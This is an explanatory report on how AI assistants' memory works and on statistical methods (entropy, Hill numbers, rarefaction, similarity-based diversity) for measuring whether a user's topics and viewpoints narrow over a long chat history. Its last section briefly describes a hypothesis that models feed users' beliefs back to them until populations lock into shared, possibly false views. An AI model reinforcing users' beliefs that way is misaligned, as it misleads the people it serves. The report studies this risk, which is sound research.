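# Measuring whether a user's topics and viewpoints narrow over a long history with an AI assistant

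## How assistants remember users, and what can narrow

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early versions kept no information between conversations, so a user had to explain her job again in each new one. Since 2024 the three companies have added memory, which stores information from past conversations and uses it in later answers. A user's stored profile is the information that memory holds about them at a given time. A user's history is all of their conversations with one assistant, in chronological order. Some histories now span several years.

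Narrowing is a sustained fall, within one user's history, in the range of topics the user raises or of viewpoints and options the user receives. Researchers who study search engines and social media call a version of this the filter bubble, in which a system that adapts to a person's tastes ends up showing that person little else. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that assistants could confine users in the same way if their answers keep adapting to users' stated beliefs. The study measures what memory contains, not whether anyone's views or interests narrowed.

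### One fact on its way through memory

Suppose a user mentions in passing that she likes to photograph wildlife. The first step in remembering this is extraction, in which software picks the remark out of the conversation. In ChatGPT's original design, which OpenAI launched in April 2024 as saved memories, the model did this during the conversation by sending a sentence to an internal tool. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the successor as a background process that synthesizes a profile from many past conversations, whether or not the user asked it to remember anything. Claude, by contrast, used to summarize conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added topics to memory during them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

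The assistant then stores the fact as text in a list, a running summary or a short file on one topic, where it can change without the user editing it. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went to Singapore in July 2026. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it in ChatGPT, and in the current version of Claude it leaves the memory entry in place.

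Months later the user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and the system has to find the fact again, a step called retrieval. ChatGPT looks for context when this is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It does not search the whole history for every response. Besides its memory, Claude has a search over past chats that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first looks up passages related to the question and then gives them to the model.

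The model retains nothing between conversations, so the retrieved text must go into the prompt, the text the model processes before it answers. This step is called insertion. The profile can also affect an answer indirectly, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, and the wording affects which pages the answer draws on.

OpenAI published answers to the Singapore request with and without memory. Without memory, the user gets three days of Marina Bay, Chinatown, Kampong Glam and Little India, ending at the botanic gardens or Sentosa's beaches. With memory, she gets a full day at the Mandai wildlife parks, a glasshouse that suits photography, and advice to skip both Sentosa and a packed tour of the usual sights. OpenAI picked this pair to advertise the feature, so it isn't evidence of how often or how strongly memory changes answers. But it shows that a profile can remove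 some options while adding others, so a simple count of suggestions might not fall.

In the last step, the user responds to what she has read. After reading about the Night Safari, she might ask which lens works in the dark, a question the generic itinerary probably wouldn't have prompted. The system extracts facts from that conversation too, so her profile now holds more about wildlife photography. If this happens often enough, a passing remark could shape much of her history with the assistant. The cycle could also stop, because the system may never retrieve the fact, or she may ignore the suggestion and ask about food instead.

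### Defaults and switches in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has the widest range of sources. Depending on plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions that the user writes), files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's help page does not state whether memory is on by default. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a guide by a vendor of browser extensions, reports that it was on by default in the one account it pictured in September, which is weak evidence for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

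Memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default Claude does not store health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, though users can opt in to most of these topics. The exclusion of politics is especially relevant to viewpoints, because it means that by default Claude has no stored political profile to draw on when it answers. A user's job and home town might have some of the same effect as a political profile, but that is a separate question.

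Gemini can draw on past chats and on other Google apps, and the two have opposite defaults. It has used past chats by default since the launch announced in August 2025 in Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending this to free users everywhere except Europe. Access to Gmail, Photos and other Google apps is off by default, as Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* explains. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* notes that the past-chats setting stays on for users who decline app access by tapping "Not now".

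The companies offer similar switches under different names. The Gemini column follows Google's help pages, of which the most detailed dates from March 2026.

| What the user wants | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop memory in all chats | Memory switch; past chats remain | Pause (keeps the profile unused) or reset (deletes it) | Switch for past chats; separate switches for saved information and each connected app |
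| Read the profile | Summary, possibly incomplete | Full list of topics | List of saved information; log of past chats |
| Hold a chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| Hold a chat that does not use the profile | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Pause memory first | Personal Intelligence off for that chat |

Users and researchers can easily confuse the last two rows. A temporary chat in ChatGPT adds nothing to the profile but may still draw on it, unless the user chooses otherwise before the first message. In Gemini, by contrast, a chat with personalization off ignores the profile, but Google may still save the chat and use it to personalize a later one. Comparing answers with and without the profile requires the kind of control described in the last row. Gemini nearly provides this comparison with an option to regenerate a personalized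 response without personalization.

The profile is harder to read than to switch off. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. A profile may also contain information from outside the chat history stored with it, because Claude and Gemini can both import memory from other assistants. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how a user can upload an entire chat history from a rival assistant.

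### What donated memory records contain

Two research teams have studied ChatGPT's memory using data that users exported and donated. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 people through the survey platform Prolific, mostly from the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They found 2,050 memory updates in the exports of 65 participants and searched the user message just before each update for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". Only 84 of the messages (4%) contained such a phrase, so ChatGPT had stored the other 96% of the updates without a detectable request.

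Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the exercise on a larger and quite different sample of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the crowdwork platform Clickworker, with histories up to February 2026. Of these users, 766 had memory entries, 7,051 in total. The researchers again searched the message before each entry for trigger phrases, this time in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They allowed for misspellings, setting the tolerance after checking 200 messages by hand. By this measure, 95.36% of the entries were automatic.

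The two figures are strikingly close for such different users, but they share a weakness. Both methods count an entry as automatic whenever the last message lacks a listed phrase, so they would misclassify a request made in unusual words or a few messages earlier. Such errors would have to be very common to overturn the result. Automatic entries are also not necessarily unwelcome. OpenAI has long told users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

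Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries and found personal data, as European data protection law defines it, in 28% of them. The 52% that held psychological material, such as goals, preferences, beliefs or fears, are more relevant to narrowing because these facts are the most likely to skew a recommendation. The researchers judged 84% of entries to be based directly on what the user had written. The labels are approximate. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on personal data 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

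Zaman and Hoque focused on health and reported health disclosures in 41% of entries, but this figure deserves less trust. Their own risk scores put 82% of the same entries at the level reserved for texts with no personal health data. The classifier probably counted ages and occupations as health information, since such "socio-demographic proxies" make up 62% of the supposed disclosures.

Users with any profile entries had about nine each in the second sample and about 32 in the first, which had mostly heavier users. A history of a hundred or more conversations was thus reduced to a page of notes, and the system chose what to include far more often than the user did.

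All of this concerns the older saved memories. The question of who triggered an entry mostly doesn't apply to background synthesis, which runs without any request. Evidence is also becoming harder to get. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 a prose summary had replaced the list of entries as the default, and that, as far as they could tell, ChatGPT's data export no longer contained memory entries. Anthropic says Claude's exports do include memory.

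### Topics, viewpoints and the basis of answers

People who say that an assistant "narrows" its users may mean any of three changes. The user may raise fewer topics, the assistant may offer fewer viewpoints or options on a given question, or its answers may depend increasingly on the stored profile, so that removing the profile would noticeably change the answer to the same question. An invented history shows how these changes can occur separately.

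Lena runs a small shop and has about 100 conversations a month with her assistant. From January to March, they divide evenly among cooking, travel, bookkeeping and city politics. When she asks about her city's upcoming vote on a congestion charge, the assistant sets out four positions: introduce the charge, reject it, exempt traders, or improve the buses first. Deleting her profile would hardly change this answer.

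From April to June her accounts are overdue, and 85% of her conversations are about bookkeeping. This narrows only her topics. When she asks about the charge, she still gets four positions, and the profile still makes no difference.

By July the accounts are done and the four topics are back in balance. Meanwhile the company has released a model that writes shorter answers, and every user, including Lena, now gets two positions on the charge, for and against, instead of four. This narrowing of viewpoints was caused by the new model, not by anything the assistant remembers about her, so deleting her profile would not bring back the other two positions.

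In October an update restores the four positions, and her topics stay as varied as in January. By now, though, the profile includes her shop, her van and her suppliers across town. The assistant ranks the four positions by what each would cost a trader who drives, and without the profile the ranking and the recommendation would be different. She receives as many viewpoints as ever, but the assistant now evaluates them by her circumstances, which may be useful to a shopkeeper deciding how to vote.

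Each change shows up in different data. Lena's own messages are enough to detect the spring change, for instance with topic entropy, which measures how evenly conversations are spread over topics. The summer change shows up only in the assistant's answers. Detecting the autumn change requires asking the assistant a fixed question, called a probe question, once with the profile in place and once without it. The size of the difference between the answers is called profile dependence. Old conversations can't replace the run without the profile. Lena's tax deadline caused the spring change (user-driven narrowing), and the company's new model caused the summer change (system-driven narrowing).

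In real histories the three may well change together, since a profile that skews the assistant's answers can also skew the user's next question. Testing this hypothesis requires measuring them separately.

### Narrower users and more similar users

Narrowing is a change in one user over time, whereas homogenization means that users become more alike. One can increase while the other decreases.

A group of users can homogenize even as each user's topics broaden. For example, among three people with equally long histories, one might ask only about football in January, another only about cooking and the third only about tax. By December, each might divide their questions evenly among all three subjects. Each person would have broadened from one topic to three, but the group, which had no topics in common in January, would have become indistinguishable by topic.

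In the reverse case, three people start the year with the same varied interests, and each ends it discussing a single subject different from the others'. Each person narrows while the group becomes more diverse. In both cases, the pooled conversations are one third football, one third cooking and one third tax in both January and December, so a company that tracked only the overall mix of topics on its platform would see no change.

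A model that gives everyone much the same answer could make its users more alike. A stored personal profile leads to different answers for different people, so it could narrow each user's topics and viewpoints while keeping users different from one another. Whether users are becoming more or less alike therefore does not show whether any one of them has narrowed.

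## Topic entropy and its estimation

Analysts compute topic entropy over a window, a stretch of the history such as a month or 100 conversations. They file each conversation under one topic and work out each topic's share of the total. The choice of topics affects the result, but assume for now that the labels are right. If pᵢ is the share of topic i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Claude Shannon published the formula in 1948, and ecologists adopted it in the 1950s to describe the variety of species in a habitat, as Anne Chao recounts in *My Entropy ‘Pearl’* (2016). Most of the methods below come from ecology, with conversations in place of animals and topics in place of species.

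Lena, the shopkeeper, divided her winter conversations evenly among four topics. Each topic adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so her entropy is 2 bits. If one topic took 70% of her conversations and the other three took 10% each, the largest would add 0.36 bits and each of the others 0.33, for a total of 1.36 bits. During her tax season, when 85% of her conversations are about bookkeeping and the rest are split evenly among the other three topics, the total is 0.85 bits.

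Entropy is easier to interpret as an effective number of topics, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. This is 2^H if the entropy H is in bits, or e^H if it is in nats. The three cases above have 4, about 2.6 and about 1.8 effective topics.

Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that the conversion is essential because raw entropy misleads people who read it as a measure of variety. A forest with 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (4 bits against 3). Similarly, a user who goes from 16 equally common topics to eight loses half of her effective topics but only a quarter of her entropy. Jost calls the converted figure the "true diversity". Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) dispute that name in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, but the conversion is useful whatever the result is called.

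### When measures disagree about who is narrower

The effective number of topics belongs to a family called Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, who described them in 1973:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q sets how much weight common topics get. At q = 0 the formula counts topics, so one question about beekeeping matters as much as a topic the user raises every day. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes the exponential of Shannon entropy, which weights topics in proportion to their shares. At q = 2 it gives 1/Σpᵢ², which depends mostly on the largest topics. Σpᵢ² is the Simpson index, the probability that two conversations picked at random have the same topic.

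Suppose Tom divides his conversations evenly among four topics, while Ruth spends 55% of hers on one topic and 5% on each of nine others.

| Measure | Tom | Ruth | Who is narrower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic count (q = 0) | 4 | 10 | Tom |
| Effective number from Shannon entropy (q = 1) | 4 | 5.3 | Tom |
| Inverse Simpson index (q = 2) | 4 | 3.1 | Ruth |

Ruth asks about more topics than Tom, but one subject dominates her history. The count is more useful for checking whether she is losing her occasional interests, and the Simpson figure for checking whether she is preoccupied with a single subject. The measures can also disagree about changes within one history. If Tom's pattern turned into Ruth's over a year, he would have broadened by two measures and narrowed by the third.

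This happens with real data too. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, compared spiders in plots where foresters had logged the hemlocks with spiders in plots where they had left dying trees standing. The logged plots had more species (37 against 26) and a higher Shannon figure (14.4 against 12.1), but a lower Simpson figure (6.8 against 7.8). Equalizing the number of spiders did not change which plots scored higher on each measure, although the confidence intervals for the Shannon and Simpson figures overlapped. The paper recommends reporting at least these three measures.

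The count is also hard to estimate reliably. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, the count depends heavily on sample size, the Shannon figure moderately and the Simpson figure only weakly. *Monitoring recovery of tree diversity during tropical forest restoration* tracked forest plots yearly and found that the estimated species count was still rising when extrapolated to twice the sample size, so the final estimate was only a minimum. A chat history with a long tail of one-off questions is likely to pose the same problem. Shannon entropy is a sensible main measure, with the count and the Simpson figure reported alongside it.

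### Why heavier use looks like broader use

The obvious way to estimate entropy is to put the observed topic shares into the formula. The result, called the plug-in estimate, is too low on average. A window with one conversation always gets an estimate of zero, however varied the user's interests, and a window with 20 conversations can never show more than 20 effective topics.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the approximate size of the error. The curve −p ln p bends downwards, so random errors in an observed share lower its average value, whichever direction they go. For a topic with true share p, the loss is about half the curvature, 1/p, times the variance of the observed share, p(1−p)/N, where N is the number of conversations. That comes to (1−p)/(2N). Adding this up over K topics gives a total shortfall of about

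(K−1)/(2N) nats

With 40 topics, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.39 nats (0.56 bits) at 50 conversations and 0.06 bits at 500. It is less accurate when there are few conversations. If all 40 topics are equally common, the exact shortfall at 50 conversations is 0.66 bits.

The error looks much worse in effective topics. A user with 40 equally common topics would appear to have about 25 in a window of 50 conversations and about 38 in a window of 500. If she used the assistant ten times as much with no change in her interests, an uncorrected chart would show her range growing by half. Heavier use could also hide real narrowing, because the shrinking error would raise the estimate while her range was falling.

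Windows in real histories are often small. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 300 users, who averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or about 20 a month. These users were fairly committed, since the study required at least 100 conversations. With 40 topics, a typical monthly window would be far too small for the formula to be accurate.

*Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) tracked the yearly entropy of what Twitter users shared across 21 political topics. Average retweets per user rose from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018. For a user whose interests covered all 21 topics and never changed, the formula predicts that this growth alone would raise measured entropy by about 0.5 nats. Anyone who finds a rise in entropy over such a period therefore needs to check it against the change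 in volume before concluding that interests broadened.

Dividing entropy by its maximum possible value rescales it to between 0 and 1 but does not correct for differences in the number of inputs. *The Well-Being Palette* (2026), which computed monthly entropy for people choosing from 72 words, makes this point.

### Correcting for small samples

The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds an estimate of the shortfall to the plug-in entropy. With entropy in nats, this estimate is the number of topics that occur in the window minus one, divided by twice the number of conversations. This calculation uses the number of categories observed, as does the version in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), but Miller's formula assumes that the number of categories is known, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes.

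For the user with 40 equal topics, a window of 50 conversations would contain about 29 of them on average. The correction would then be about 0.28 nats, raising the estimate from 25 effective topics to between 33 and 34, still well short of 40. Basing the correction on the full list of topic labels, rather than on the topics observed, would overcorrect for a user who never touches most of them. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof that, with or without the correction, the worst-case error does not shrink to zero if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of categories. A finer list of topics therefore requires disproportionately more conversations.

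Chao's approach estimates what is missing from the window. It starts from an idea that Alan Turing developed and I. J. Good later published. The share of observations in categories seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a new category. If 12 of 50 conversations are on topics that occur nowhere else in the window, the next conversation has roughly a 24% chance of opening a new topic. The remaining 76% is the sample coverage, the estimated share of the user's conversations that fall under topics already seen.

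Entropy can be written in terms of these discovery rates:

H = Σₖ (1/k) × (chance that a conversation's topic did not occur in k others)

Here k runs from 1 to infinity. For k smaller than the number of conversations in the window, the data give unbiased estimates of these chances. For larger k, *Entropy and the species accumulation curve* (Chao, Wang and Jost, 2013) extrapolates from the numbers of topics seen once and seen twice. According to Chao, the resulting estimator generally outperformed existing ones in simulations. She also notes that no estimator can be unbiased for every set of shares at a fixed sample size.

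Mislabelled conversations can distort this method's estimates. If the software files one tax question under "law" by mistake, it may create a topic that occurs only once, which the estimator will treat as evidence of further unseen topics. When data are very sparse, the estimate may also be wrong but look plausible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared corrections for estimating mutual information, a related quantity, in neural networks. With sparse data, the Miller–Madow correction produced negative values, which are easy to recognise as errors because mutual information cannot be negative. The coverage-based corrections also failed, but produced plausible values.

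### Comparing equal samples

An alternative is to leave the bias in and make it similar everywhere. Rarefaction does this by cutting each window down to the same size:

1. Choose a number of conversations that every window can supply, say 50.
2. Draw 50 at random from each window and compute the effective number of topics.
3. Repeat many times and average the results.

Chao, Gotelli and colleagues give formulas that replace the random draws. A large experiment at *The Washington Post* shows the method at work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, compared readers who got AI answers above their search results with readers who got the results alone. The readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, so they might have encountered more topics simply by consuming more. On everything they consumed, they averaged 5.58 effective topics against 4.63.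 The researchers then drew two articles or answers at random for each reader, and the averages fell to 4.67 and 3.71, leaving the gap at 0.96. (Two items can cover more than two topics here because the study gives each article a mixture of topics.)

This check rules out the number of items as the explanation, but an AI answer and an article are different kinds of item. The study gave each answer the average topic mixture of the articles it cited, up to five, so one answer tends to cover more topics than one article. This probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. An analyst of chat histories would face the same issue if some conversations were a single question and others were long and moved between subjects.

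Comparing equal numbers of conversations also understates differences in topic diversity. Twenty conversations may be enough to describe a user with three topics but far too few for one with 40, so rarefaction removes more of the broader user's topics. *Diversity–Elevation Relationships of Vascular Plants in Austral Temperate Ecosystems Are Strata Dependent* therefore equalized coverage, comparing samples that were equally complete. For a chat history, this means reducing each window until it reaches the same coverage, perhaps 80%. Equal counts are adequate for testing whether a user narrowed, but equal coverage is better for measuring how much.

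### Choosing the window

The analyst can also avoid unequal samples by defining a window as 100 consecutive conversations. This helps because, as *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) shows, the Miller–Madow correction at a fixed sample size shifts each entropy estimate but doesn't change the difference between two estimates unless the number of observed categories changes.

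Windows with a fixed number of conversations no longer match the calendar. At 20 conversations a month, a window of 100 lasts five months and could include a whole tax season. A heavy user might fill one in a week, so a single work project could be mistaken for a sharp narrowing of interests. Monthly windows avoid this, but for many users they contain too few conversations.

Consecutive conversations also tend to cluster by topic, which breaks the assumption of independent draws behind the formulas above. A hundred conversations with long runs on the same subject carry less information than a hundred scattered ones. For rarefaction, drawing 50 conversations at random from a six-month window preserves the six-month mix of topics, while taking the first 50 may capture only a few busy weeks.

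An analyst can reasonably use windows of 100 conversations for the main analysis and record the dates each window covers, then repeat the analysis with quarterly windows cut to the same number of conversations. If a trend appears in only one version, the choice of window may have produced it.

### Turnover and returning topics

Entropy does not depend on which topics a user discusses. If Lena switched from discussing cooking, travel, bookkeeping and politics in equal measure to discussing chess, gardening, astronomy and Spanish in equal measure, her entropy would stay at 2 bits.

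The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two windows measures turnover, so it detects the change. It is the entropy of the two windows combined with equal weight, minus the average of their separate entropies. When Lena replaces every topic, the combined window has eight equal topics and 3 bits of entropy, so the divergence is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the maximum. If she replaced only two of the four topics, it would be 0.5 bits, and if nothing changed, it would be zero. Jost's conversion also applies here, so raising 2 to the power of the divergence gives an effective number of distinct windows, from 1 when the two are identical to 2 when they share no topics.

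*Evaluating Cognitive-Behavioral Fixation via Multimodal User Viewing Patterns on Social Media* (2025) lists the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a common way to track shifts in users' interests. But the divergence becomes infinite if the later window contains a topic that the earlier one lacked, which happens constantly in chat histories. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity* (Gotelli and Chao, 2013) describes several similarity indices from ecology that would work here.

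Small windows make turnover look too high. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a form of mutual information, because it measures how much information a conversation's topic gives about which window it came from, and the plug-in estimate of mutual information is biased upwards. With 40 topics and two windows of 50 conversations, the first-order bias is about 0.28 bits. The true divergence between Lena's balanced winter and her tax season is also about 0.28 bits, so chance alone could look like a real change of that size. The analyst can get a baseline by shuffling the conversations between the two windows many times and computing the divergence after each shuffle, and then count only the excess over this baseline as turnover.

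A series of divergences also shows how quickly a user's topics change. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) points out that the number of distinct topics can be the same for someone whose interests drift gradually and someone who jumps abruptly between subjects. Gradual drift would give small divergences from one window to the next, while a sudden switch would give one large divergence.

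Turnover does not measure whether dropped topics come back, so it can be paired with the return rate, which is the share of dropped topics that reappear within a set period, such as the next three windows. If a user dropped ten topics in spring and six reappeared by the end of the year, the return rate would be 60%. A high rate suggests that the user's topics follow seasons and projects, while a low rate suggests that the user has abandoned those interests or taken them elsewhere.

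It is safer to count a topic as dropped only if it made up at least 5% of the previous window. A topic that makes up 2% of a user's conversations has a 13% chance of being absent from a window of 100 by luck, while for a 5% topic the chance is below 1%. The analyst should also exclude topics dropped too recently for the full return period to have passed, since including them would lower the return rate.

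### A trend for each user

The trend in users' average monthly entropy can be misleading, because the mix of users changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that population trends in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot reflected differences between people who had started at different times, not changes within individual users. If late adopters each came with one narrow purpose, the average would fall even if nobody's topics narrowed.

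The model should therefore give each user a line of their own:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ·t + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is user i's corrected entropy in nats for the window centred t months after the first conversation, aᵢ is the user's starting level, bᵢ is the monthly slope and eᵢₜ is the residual. Because entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of topics, a slope of −0.02 means about 2% fewer effective topics each month, or 21% fewer after a year.

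Slopes from short histories are noisy, so a multilevel model treats the individual slopes as draws from a common distribution and pulls the least certain ones towards the average. It estimates both the average slope and how much users really differ. It cannot separate the effect of growing experience from a steady trend that affects everyone, such as gradual changes to the product, because each user's experience increases along with calendar time.

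A straight line also fits some histories badly. Lena's range fell sharply in spring and recovered by summer, and a line through her four quarters would slope slightly upwards. Narrowing means a sustained fall, so the analyst should plot each window's value alongside the line and check that the later values stay low.

To put an interval around a user's slope, the analyst can resample the conversations within each window, recompute the corrected entropies, refit the line, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the slopes forms the interval. Resampling in blocks of neighbouring conversations accounts for their tendency to cluster. A plain resample cannot contain a topic that the original window missed, so Chao, Gotelli and colleagues add an estimate of the unseen categories before resampling. For a claim about users in general, the analyst should resample whole users, as Lee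 and colleagues did with readers.

The published result should include the window size, the correction, the average slope with its interval, and the spread of slopes across users. Any count of "narrowing users" should also be compared with the number expected by chance, because among 300 users with no real trend, seven or eight would still have a slope whose 95% interval is entirely below zero.

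## How the definition of a topic changes the result

Omar, an invented user, splits his first months with an assistant evenly between Python programming and baking. A year later, 10% of his conversations are about baking and 90% are about programming, spread evenly over six subfields such as databases, web design and machine learning. If the only topics are programming and baking, his topic entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.47 bits, or from 2 to 1.4 effective topics. If each subfield is its own topic, his entropy rises from 1.00 to 2.80 bits, or from 2 to 6.9 effective topics.

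Both results are correct, because entropy on the fine list is the sum of two parts:

H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ w_g H_g

Here w_g is the share of conversations in field g, such as programming, and H_g is the entropy of the subfields within that field. At first all of Omar's programming is Python, so the second part is zero. Later the sum is 0.47 + 0.9 × 2.58 = 2.80 bits. His attention narrowed across fields and broadened within one of them. An analyst can report both parts if the topic list has two levels, but many lists have only one.

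### Fixed lists, clusters and mixtures

A fixed taxonomy is a list of categories that researchers write in advance. A language model then assigns each conversation to a category, and two conversations count as different only if their categories differ. OpenAI's taxonomy for studying ChatGPT use has 24 categories, including separate ones for computer programming and for cooking and recipes, so Omar's topics narrow under this taxonomy. *ShareChat* (2025) used only seven, such as "Technical Help" and "Writing". Broad categories make studies easy to compare, but a user could lose a dozen interests within one category without changing the result.

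Researchers can instead derive the categories from the conversations. Software converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied both methods to the same 202,590 conversations, donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For OpenAI's taxonomy, GPT-5-mini labelled each conversation from its first five exchanges. For the clusters, the researchers embedded the first ten exchanges, split each country's conversations into 500 small clusters and merged these into 36 to 53 topics.

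The four countries looked much like the rest of the world under OpenAI's taxonomy, with practical guidance as the largest broad group (28.8%). The clusters separated uses that the broad groups combine. Health was the largest topic in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. Self-reflection was a top-five topic in Brazil and outside the top 15 everywhere else. A user who stopped asking about religious practice and started asking about symptoms could move from one cluster to another while staying within practical guidance.

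The analyst also chooses how detailed the clusters are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella inspected each country's cluster tree to decide where to stop merging, aiming for about 50 topics. So the difference between Pakistan's 53 topics and Brazil's 36 isn't evidence that Pakistani users asked about more things.

The boundaries between topics also depend on the data. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) clustered chatbot conversations and got separate topics for databases, software development and web programming, but a single topic for cooking, recipes and event planning. If Omar's six subfields fell evenly into those three programming topics, his entropy would rise to 1.9 bits. A baker who took up wedding planning would seem to have stayed on the same topic. Letting a language model create the categories does not solve this, since *Agentic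 Clustering* (2026) reports that most such methods do not control the level of detail well.

Topic models describe each conversation as a mixture, say 60% history and 40% politics, and the analyst averages the mixtures into a profile of the user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. It modelled each user separately and chose the number of topics by how coherent and distinct they were. The best number ranged from 5 to 25. Some of this range is real variation in breadth, but each user had asked between 25 and 380 different questions, and a longer history can support more topics.

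Gârbacea and colleagues trained a single model with 10 topics on everyone's questions so that they could compare users. This puts all users on the same scale, but it loses detail for anyone whose questions would cover 25 topics. Averaging also loses information, because a user whose every question combines science and history gets the same profile as one who alternates between the two.

### Similarity instead of categories

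On a flat list of topics, databases are as different from web design as they are from baking. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold proposed a diversity measure that takes similarity into account. In the form that *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives, it is

D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The matrix Z holds the similarity of each pair of topics, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between topic i and the topic of a conversation drawn at random from the window. If different topics have nothing in common, (Zp)ᵢ is pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers. The similarities can come from embeddings or from a topic tree, just as *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) derives the similarity of species from a taxonomic tree.

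The Vendi score needs no topics at all. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a matrix of the similarities between all n items, here conversations, and divide it by n. They then compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, which show how much of the collection lies along each independent direction, and take the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score of n conversations is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other Hill orders, including q = 2, where the score depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix.

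Suppose any two of Omar's programming subfields have a similarity of 0.8, and baking has a similarity of 0 to each of them. The table gives his effective number of topics under each measure.

| Measure | Early | Late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, two topics | 2.0 | 1.4 | Narrower |
| Entropy, baking and three programming topics | 2.0 | 3.7 | Broader |
| Entropy, baking and six programming topics | 2.0 | 6.9 | Broader |
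| Leinster–Cobbold, q = 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Narrower |
| Vendi score, q = 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Broader |
| Vendi score, q = 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Narrower |

The Leinster–Cobbold measure depends only on each topic's average similarity to the rest of the window, and a question about databases is very similar to most of Omar's other questions. The Vendi score also reflects how the differences relate to one another. Each subfield has something that the other five lack, and at q = 1 these small differences add up. Friedman and Dieng consider this an advantage. At q = 1, the Leinster–Cobbold measure shows Omar narrowing if the similarity between his subfields is above about 0.60, while the Vendi score does so only above about 0.90.

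However, similarity has no natural scale. Analysts commonly convert a distance d between two topics into a similarity of e^(−ud), where they choose u. Suppose the distance is 0.3 between any two programming subfields and 1 between programming and baking. Omar's Leinster–Cobbold figure then falls slightly, from 1.46 to 1.42, if u = 1, but rises from 1.91 to 2.44 if u = 3.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this general kind in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were. No measure responded to only one of these. Six measures ranked the simulated collections almost perfectly on all three, but none did so with real sentences from Wikipedia. The average distance between pairs, a popular measure, did worse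 than several alternatives, and its weaknesses varied with the embedding model.

For Omar, a single score of this kind combines a rise in the number of topics with a fall in the distance between them. Su and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the component of interest. If no component has priority, they suggest Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score at q = 1. They tested the measures on single sentences, so the ranking might not hold for whole conversations.

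### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used six measures to look for falling diversity in real conversations, and some results depended on the measure. It proposes that models learn beliefs from users, repeat them to users and then learn them again, until a population settles on shared and possibly false beliefs.

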